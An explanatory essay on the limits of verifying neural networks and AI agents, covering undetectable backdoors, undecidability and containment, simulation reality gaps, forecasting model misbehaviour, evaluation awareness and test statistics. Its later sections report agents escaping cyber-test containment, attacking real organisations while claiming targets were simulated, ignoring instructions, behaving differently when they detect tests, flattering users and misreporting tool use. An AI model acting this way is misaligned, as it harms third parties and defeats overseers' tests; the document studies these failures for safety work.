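SAT solvers fail on some formulas, including short ones. One such formula encodes the claim that eleven pigeons fit into ten holes with one pigeon per hole. The claim is obviously false, but as the numbers of pigeons and holes grow, the standard solving method needs exponentially many steps to refute it. Solvers also fail on formulas that encode breaking a good cipher, and cryptographers rely on this. Whether checking a trained network is more like checking a chip design or breaking a cipher is an empirical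 question, unless someone builds the network to be hard to check.

### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a network's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for loan decisions. With a backdoor, the company could sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

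Goldwasser and colleagues first showed how to add a backdoor to any model so that a black-box tester cannot find it. The method uses a *digital signature*, a string of bits that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer if the input carries a valid signature. Finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers assume nobody can do in a reasonable time. Even a tester who has seen some triggering inputs cannot create a new one. In the earlier example of a network that failed on one image, the tester could at least say that failures were rare. Here the key holder can make a small change to almost any input to trigger the backdoor, and testing would not reveal it.

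This first construction leaves the signature check in the network's weights, where an inspector might notice it. The second is meant to withstand an inspector with full access, but it covers only certain simple training methods. One of them, *random Fourier features*, keeps the random numbers in the model's first stage fixed and trains only the stage after it. The attacker follows this procedure but draws the random numbers from a slightly altered distribution that depends on a secret key.

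Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can tell the altered model from an unaltered one, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Some modern encryption relies on the same kind of assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs. Its security depends on the assumed difficulty of finding a *planted clique*, a group of points that someone has secretly connected to one another in an otherwise random network of connections.

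These results go further than NP-completeness because an attacker can produce hard cases at will, and those cases look like the ordinary output of the training method. This also limits verifiers. Suppose a training method always produced networks whose answers stayed the same under small changes to the input, and an attacker could plant undetectable backdoors. A fast, sound verifier could not certify any backdoored network. If it regularly certified honestly trained networks, its answers would distinguish the two kinds, which is impossible under the cryptographic assumption. So it could certify hardly any of the honestly trained networks either.

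The strongest guarantee has not been shown for deep networks or language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow it. The bank may be able to avoid the danger without detecting the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. The company then has to do extra computation, and the proof does not help if the bank relies on the company to design the procedure. Adding random noise to each application can disable a backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large the triggering change is. Training the delivered network a little more is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues built signature-based backdoors that survive it.

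### Halting, Rice's theorem and unlimited inputs

The problems above are all *decidable*, meaning that for each one a program exists that always gives the right answer eventually, even if it takes longer than the age of the universe. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Then one could write a program D that takes any program as input and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. When D is given its own text, it stops exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong about D.

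*Rice's theorem*, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, extends this to other questions about behaviour. If a property concerns the results a program computes rather than how its code looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. "Never gives a dangerous answer" is such a property once someone has defined dangerous answers.

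Both theorems concern a single method that must work for every program, including programs that may never stop, so neither makes it impossible to verify a fixed network with a bounded input. Such a network performs a set number of operations and always stops. If it has finitely many possible inputs, a program can in principle run the network on all of them. For a ReLU network with real-valued inputs, a program can in principle check every activation pattern.

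A transformer *encoder* reads a text and returns a result such as "spam" or "not spam". No program can decide, for every encoder that can read texts of any length, whether there is a text it accepts. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved this in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* using a puzzle that asks for a triangular arrangement of tiles, of any size, in which all neighbours match. No program can decide for every set of tiles whether such an arrangement exists. They wrote arrangements out row by row as text and, for each set of tiles, designed an encoder that uses attention to find each tile's neighbours and accepts the text only if they all match. A program that could always tell whether an encoder accepts some text would therefore solve the tile puzzle.

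The result changes once there are limits on the text or the arithmetic:

| Length of text | Arithmetic | Finding an accepted text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact, or with precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | A fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| At most n tokens, with n written in binary | Any that a computer can carry out | NEXPTIME-complete |
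| At most n tokens, with difficulty measured against n itself | Any that a computer can carry out | NP-complete |

*NEXPTIME* is the counterpart of NP in which checking a "yes" may take exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so these entries do not depend on an unproved assumption. But the last two rows describe the same task. It looks harder in the third row because complexity is measured against the length of the input, and a limit of a million tokens takes only 20 binary digits to write down.

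Deployed language models have a maximum input length and use a fixed number of bits, so the undecidable case does not apply to a single run. The hardness results also rely on *hardmax* attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions in the text. Sälzer and colleagues do not know whether the results hold for *softmax* attention, the usual kind, which gives every position some weight.

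Questions about an agent's behaviour can become undecidable again if the agent runs in a loop and has unlimited storage. To carry out any computation, its language model only has to follow a fixed table of rules for reading a symbol, writing another, moving to a neighbouring place in storage and remembering which rule comes next. No algorithm can determine, for every such agent, whether it will ever delete a certain file, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem.

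A limit on steps or storage makes the question decidable again, and all real computers have limited storage. But one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, so a method that may have to examine them all is impractical.

### Whether a superintelligence could be contained

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They assumed it could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strictly containing it would require a procedure that always determines correctly, in advance, whether running a given program on given data will harm humans.

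Suppose this procedure exists. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is valid, but strict containment in this sense requires a correct answer for every program. A developer needs to approve only some programs and can refuse the rest. Linux already takes this approach. It lets users load small programs into its core only after a checker has established that they will stop and will not touch forbidden memory. The checker rejects some harmless programs because it cannot establish that they are harmless. Rice's theorem allows this, because a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" does not decide the property. Sälzer and colleagues note that their own result also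 leaves room for incomplete methods.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what a developer has to give up. A checker that rejects everything is sound, since it never approves anything unsafe, but it is useless. Agarwal and colleagues argue that verifying language models in practice will require input domains whose structure a verifier can exploit, such as the texts that a simple grammar allows. An assistant that accepts any text and runs any code it writes is close to the system in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof. A narrower system may be much easier to approve, but it may also be less useful, and competitors may not accept the same limits. Computability theory does not determine how much usefulness a checkable design must lose.

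### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram gives a different reason to expect that nothing can replace simulation. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its state after t steps with substantially less computation than carrying out all t steps. His best-known example is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's colour at the next step depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from a single black cell, it produces a pattern that looks random.

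In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram argued that irreducibility is common wherever behaviour is not obviously simple. Many computer experiments support this hypothesis, but he had no proof even for Rule 30. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether there is a substantially faster way to compute the colour of a cell in the rule's central column.

Irreducibility has also not been proved for trained networks. It concerns the computation needed to predict one run, and one run of a network takes little compute. Verification requires a statement about all runs, which may be easy to prove even if the details of each run are unpredictable. For example, if Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, black can spread by only one cell per step, so after t steps every cell more than t places from the start is still white. This one-line proof holds for every t. A safety specification may likewise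 concern a feature that is much simpler than the system's full behaviour.

In his 2023 essay *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, Wolfram suggests that training may favour reducible behaviour, because systems that make fuller use of irreducible computation are harder to train. If he is right, irreducibility should matter less inside a single pass through a network than in long sequences of actions, where each step depends on the last and on how the environment responds. Predicting the exact outcome of such a sequence may require simulating every step.

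## Simulating the world the system will meet

Simulating a long sequence of actions also requires a model of the surroundings. As with the aircraft network, a simulator can run the real driving program, but it has to model the road, the sensors and the other drivers.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead testers. If it is more forgiving than reality, it misses real failures and creates *false confidence*, which can put an unsafe car on the road. It can also produce failures that would not happen on the road, and these *false alarms* waste engineers' time.

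### Why simulations mislead

Some errors come from what a simulation leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether models could take over a well-defended one. Two OpenAI models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But the network had no security team, real users or cloud services, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The lack of a security team probably made the task easier, but real attackers often trick employees or exploit old, forgotten equipment, and this network had neither. It is hard to tell from the omissions alone whether the success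 rate is too high or too low.

Other errors come from modelling people or programs wrongly. The intruding aircraft in Bak and Tran's simulations held a straight course, but a real pilot might turn. Recordings of real traffic avoid such simplifications, but they show how other drivers reacted to the car that made the recording. If the program under test brakes earlier than that car did, the recording does not show what the driver behind would have done, so the tester still needs a model of that driver.

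A simulation can also fail because the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, so even a tiny inaccuracy can have a large effect. A wrong date on a file may not matter for a coding task, but a language model might infer from it that its actions have no real effects.

### Driving simulators and road data

Road testing alone would take too long. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show statistically that a car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and a change to the software can require new evidence. Simulation also lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation without putting anyone at risk.

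A test of a self-driving car can be divided into six components: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the car's position, the mechanics of steering and braking, and the computer that runs the driving software. Each can be real or simulated. For example, a real computer can process simulated camera images, and a real car can react to simulated traffic. Engineers write the test scenes by hand or reconstruct them from driving logs and crash reports.

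Some simulators now use learned models to generate what the sensors would record. The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) describes one that produces both camera images and data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can change a scene by editing its layout or typing a description. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own recordings learns from limited experience, and it uses the new simulator to create rare situations. Testers most need to simulate these situations, but the results are also the hardest to check because there are few recordings to compare them with.

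Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large network as the basis for the driver, the simulator and the "critic" that assesses the driving. Sharing a network is efficient, but it could lead to the same errors in all three. If the network represents some unusual vehicle badly, the simulator may never generate a version realistic enough to expose the driver's errors.

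One way to validate a simulator is to compare its statistics with those of real traffic. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain in driving tests, cites Neural NDE, a traffic simulator whose designers required it to match real data on crashes, near misses, speeds, following distances and how drivers give way. Waabi, a developer of self-driving vehicles, argues that similar statistics do not show whether a simulator is realistic enough for validation. For instance, the overall distribution of braking could look right even if simulated cars braked too hard at junctions and too gently on motorways.

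Waabi instead runs the same scenario in simulation and in reality and compares the two. Its simulator achieved a "realism score" of 99.7%, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). This is a more direct test, but Waabi devised the measure and reported the score itself. The score may also exclude the situations that matter most, such as serious crashes, because nobody would cause one in real traffic to check a simulator.

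Axios reports that other companies do not share comparable figures. Waymo says its simulator is the most realistic so far, based on internal benchmarks. It also says that over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. This record is strong evidence of the cars' safety on the roads where they drove, but it does not measure how well the simulator predicts what would happen elsewhere.

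Researchers can also test one component at a time. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a test of simulated sensors on 50 recorded clips in which a car followed another vehicle or another vehicle cut in front of it. The researchers first simulated only the traffic and the car's movement, and gave the driving software the objects the car had detected on the real drive. They then simulated the sensors too, so the software had to detect the objects itself. Any extra drift from the real path must come from the simulated sensors or from how the software processed their data, and the researchers found little. But the clips covered only 110 to 180 metres on average, so the test is weak evidence about long drives or unusual scenes.

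*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares hundreds of matched tests in four setups, from pure simulation to real driving. Pure simulation underestimated how much real driving varies because its vehicle dynamics were too idealized. Using a real vehicle in a virtual world made steering and braking more realistic, but not sensing. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data gave the most realistic sensing.

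A more realistic simulator does not necessarily give more accurate test results. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests. Of these, 94% reported some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used more than one family of measures, such as sensing and safety outcomes. Even measuring the gap in several ways does not show which differences change a test's result. For example, a slight error in tyre grip could turn a crash into a near miss, while a strange-looking tree may have no effect.

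### Replaying real conversations before release

A language model's environment consists mainly of users and software tools. Users are hard to model, but developers have records of what users have written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used such records in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave.

Researchers took conversations with an existing model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 types of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. After the new model's release, they ran the same checks on real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

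Among the types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. For the types that OpenAI's standard tests also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time and the standard tests 54%. The standard tests use prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, so they measure how a model handles difficult cases rather than ordinary use.

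Predicting the actual frequencies was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and the correlation between forecasts and outcomes on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some types of misbehaviour are much more common than others, and any forecast that gets this right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the replays gave a better forecast than assuming no change from the previous model for 11 of the 20 types, but they were no better on average. They were closer for 8 of the 11 types that changed substantially, but a developer does not know in advance which types will change.

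Williams and colleagues finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the other forecasts retrospectively.

They also worked out where the errors came from. Let r(X→Y) be the rate at which a new model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that users had with an older model Y, and let r(X) be its real rate after release. The ratio of forecast to outcome is then

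*r(X→Y) / r(X) = [r(X→Y) / r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) / r(X)].*

The ratio r(X→Y) / r(X→X) measures the error from using old conversations instead of new ones. The ratio r(X→X) / r(X) measures the error from the replay setup, because the model and the conversations are the same and only the surrounding software differs.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from the replay setup. With a perfect setup, the largest error for any type would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate.

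Some limits would remain even with better engineering. Each replay ends after one reply, so it cannot show how a user would have responded, although simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. The sample also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. If a new model has new abilities, people will ask for things that the old conversations do not contain.

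Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. An untested model with access to the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses for OpenAI's internal coding agents. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them. Random guessing would give 50%. A more capable model might still notice differences that this one missed.

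Outside auditors usually have no access to a company's private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but would be a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model.

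### Models that detect tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that signs of this awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

Newer models are better at detecting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best.

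When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly whether conversations were tests, it identified at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional tests, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at rates much closer to the 5.4% for real ones, since users had written the prompts for their own purposes.

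*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model that can identify a test when asked afterwards may not have noticed it while answering. Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These figures are probably too low, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Some researchers therefore look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activations.

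A model's awareness of being tested matters if it changes the model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that the model always recognised would give a rate of 24% when the rate in real use was 39%. But suspicion might not be the cause, because the most obvious hazards might make the model both more suspicious and more careful. Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which altering the activations linked to awareness changed safety-related behaviour.

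Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra sometimes broke the rules of a test and gave the artificial environment as a reason. A tester who knows only that a model suspects a test therefore cannot tell whether the measured failure rate is higher or lower than it would be in real use.

### When tests did not match the real world

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because of its *sycophancy*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The trial already involved real conversations, so more realistic testing would not have solved the problem unless OpenAI also measured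 sycophancy.

In 2026 several cybersecurity tests went wrong because the agents' actions reached real organisations. In these tests, agents try to break into computer systems set up for the purpose. The testers had made different assumptions about what would keep the agents inside the test.

OpenAI assumed that its test environment would contain the agents it was testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents, and that OpenAI later confirmed they had broken out of one of its internal tests. Anthropic ran tests in an environment operated by another company, assuming that it had no connection to the open internet. A configuration mistake had left it connected, and Claude models gained access to the systems of three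 organisations.

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and relied on them to attack only the simulated network. It reported that in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack, but OpenAI notes that they did not explicitly say how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

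Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for claiming that the real people it was targeting were part of the simulation. For example, it inferred that the person in charge of a software project was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but human programmers use such files too.

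To test whether better information would have stopped the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's summary of its earlier work and restarted the task in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. When asked, the model increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

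These results suggest the belief in a simulation may have been an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. But the evidence is hard to interpret because the targets in the repeated runs really were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it showed too much awareness of the simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it has noticed the simulation, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use.

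### Finding failures in simulation

A simulation can reveal a dangerous behaviour before anyone encounters it in reality. After the summer's incidents, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra for AISI before its public release, as reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In each of 100 scenarios, the model faced a difficult security challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be available. Other language models wrote all the responses from tools and websites, so Astra's actions could not affect anyone. The researchers switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

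Help Net Security reports that Astra carried out a complete, unrequested attack on software outside the challenge in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 made none, though it ran on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before an attack was complete, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that Astra's greater awareness of the simulation may explain some of the increase. But Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. It once called a 64-character code fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

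The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the 29.2% rate does not predict how often it would occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks gave the opposite ranking. It recorded 34 instances of the more serious types of misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 by Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be right, since a model may behave better than another in everyday work but worse when a difficult task gives it an incentive to break the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

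Simulation also lets researchers change one condition and run the same situation again. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to break the rules and added one sentence to the instructions. It said that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the behaviour in those scenarios, but Astra still sometimes attacked when the instructions clearly ruled it out.

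## What a run of clean tests can support

Whether the runs come from a simulation or from real use, a tester ends up with a count of runs and a count of failures. Suppose the tester draws n inputs at random from the deployment distribution, runs the system on each, and sees no failure. If the system fails on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result is therefore evidence against every p that would have made it unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the largest p that remains satisfies

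*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.*

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up.) After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about one in a thousand. A limit of one in a billion takes three billion clean runs.

The 95% describes the test procedure and is not the probability that this system's failure rate is within the limit. A system with a failure rate above the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing. But if a company tests 20 candidate systems that each fail once in a thousand runs, on average one of them will pass a 3,000-run test, even though it is no better than the others.

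If the tester sees k failures in n runs, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance:

*Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,*

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. For a million runs, this gives:

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit, failures per million runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 7.8 |
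| 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 118 |

With 100 failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 18% above the observed rate, but with one failure it is almost five times as high. The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose someone plans 3,000 runs, which would give a limit of one in a thousand if none failed. They see one failure and extend the test to 4,742 runs, where one failure gives the same limit. A system that fails once in a thousand runs then has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

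None of these formulas contains the size of the input domain, so sampling is feasible where exhaustive testing is not. A clean test on 3,000 random images of 32 by 32 pixels gives the same limit on the failure rate as one on 3,000 random readings for the aircraft network, although there are 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a black-box tester cannot skip an input, because sampling supports a weaker claim. If every image is equally likely, a failure rate of one in a thousand still allows 10⁷³⁹⁵ bad images.

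### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who built flight-control software faced this limit on testing decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, a single copy of the software would need to run without failure for about 340,000 years to show that it meets the requirement.

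Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached a similar conclusion at NASA for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. They modelled a program that receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with the same probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then

*1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).*

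A program that barely meets the requirement fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours. One copy would take more than a million years to fail, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years to produce a first failure. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because the computers were expensive.

Some engineers hoped to do better by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures. In some large systems, about a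 third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If three versions each fail once in a thousand runs, independently of one another, all three fail together once in a billion runs, so a few thousand tests of each version would seem to be enough. But in experiments, combining versions improved reliability much less than independence would imply, partly because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. Confirming the one-in-a-billion rate by testing would take as many runs as it would for a single program with that failure rate.

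Part of this difficulty came from testing in real time on expensive machines. Butler and Finelli accepted that a system receiving one input a day could meet their standard after about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For a safety system that acts only in an emergency, the natural measure is the chance of failure each time it has to act. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that this chance is below one in 10,000 for such software. Showing that the chance is that low takes about 30,000 clean tests.

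Computing time is an even smaller obstacle for a small neural network. At the speed of Jia and Rinard's exhaustive test, three billion runs would take 22 minutes on one processor core. If the network gives one advisory per second, testing enough to support a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about eight weeks. But a tester can't collect real encounters between aircraft that quickly, so the inputs would have to come from a model of air traffic, and the limit would be only as trustworthy as that model.

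### Starting from prior knowledge

The rule of three uses nothing except the test results. A *Bayesian* calculation also includes a *prior*, which is a probability distribution that describes what someone believed about the failure rate before the test. Littlewood and Strigini use a family of priors with two parameters, a and b. The expected rate is a/b failures per hour before the test and a/(b + t₀) after t₀ hours without failure. The chance that the system then survives another t hours is

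*((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.*

To represent someone with no prior information, they use a formula equivalent to a = 1 and b = 0, which makes the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ clean hours t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, such a person should see an even chance of another 1,000, and they would need a billion clean hours to see an even chance of surviving a billion more.

A strong prior can shorten the test considerably. Suppose an engineer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure after a test of only 1,000 hours. With a = 1, the system has an even chance of surviving another b + t₀ hours after the test, so b must be 999,000. This means the engineer must have given the system an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours before the test. The test adds almost nothing, so someone who doubts the prior has little reason to accept the conclusion.

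The developer's record could supply such a prior. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, and we start with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, because it depends on the new product being similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. A developer of language models faces the same problem if a new model has abilities that its predecessors lacked.

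Assuming complete ignorance is probably too pessimistic for a simple program that engineers understand well. Some complex software has also been extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but it took years of operation to establish that record. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining test results with evidence about the development process justifies somewhat more confidence than either alone, though not nearly enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

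### How far driverless cars have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same statistics to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Other claims need different distances:

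| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

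The last row gives the distance at which cars that are 20% safer would have an 80% chance of passing the test. If they were only 5% safer, the distance for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic because they are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. In fact, drivers leave many crashes unreported, and the death rate per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

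By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. According to the first table above, three failures are compatible with a true average of up to about 7.8, which would still be a reduction of more than 85% if the human figure is right. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, a result based on many more crashes.

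The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't establish the claim about deaths. Their figure applies only if nobody dies during the test. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in them. The national death rate also covers every kind of road, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow.

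Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in either Los Angeles or Atlanta, but the Los Angeles record is stronger evidence of safety because the fleet drove farther there. At the human rate, about ten such crashes would be expected over that distance, so luck is a very poor explanation for having none. In Atlanta only about two would be expected, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

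An independent study, *Rise of the machines*, supports the general finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and described the research in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, where the cars drove few miles, their overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, because those companies do not publish how far their cars drive without a human driver. They apply their results only to the driverless vehicles they examined.

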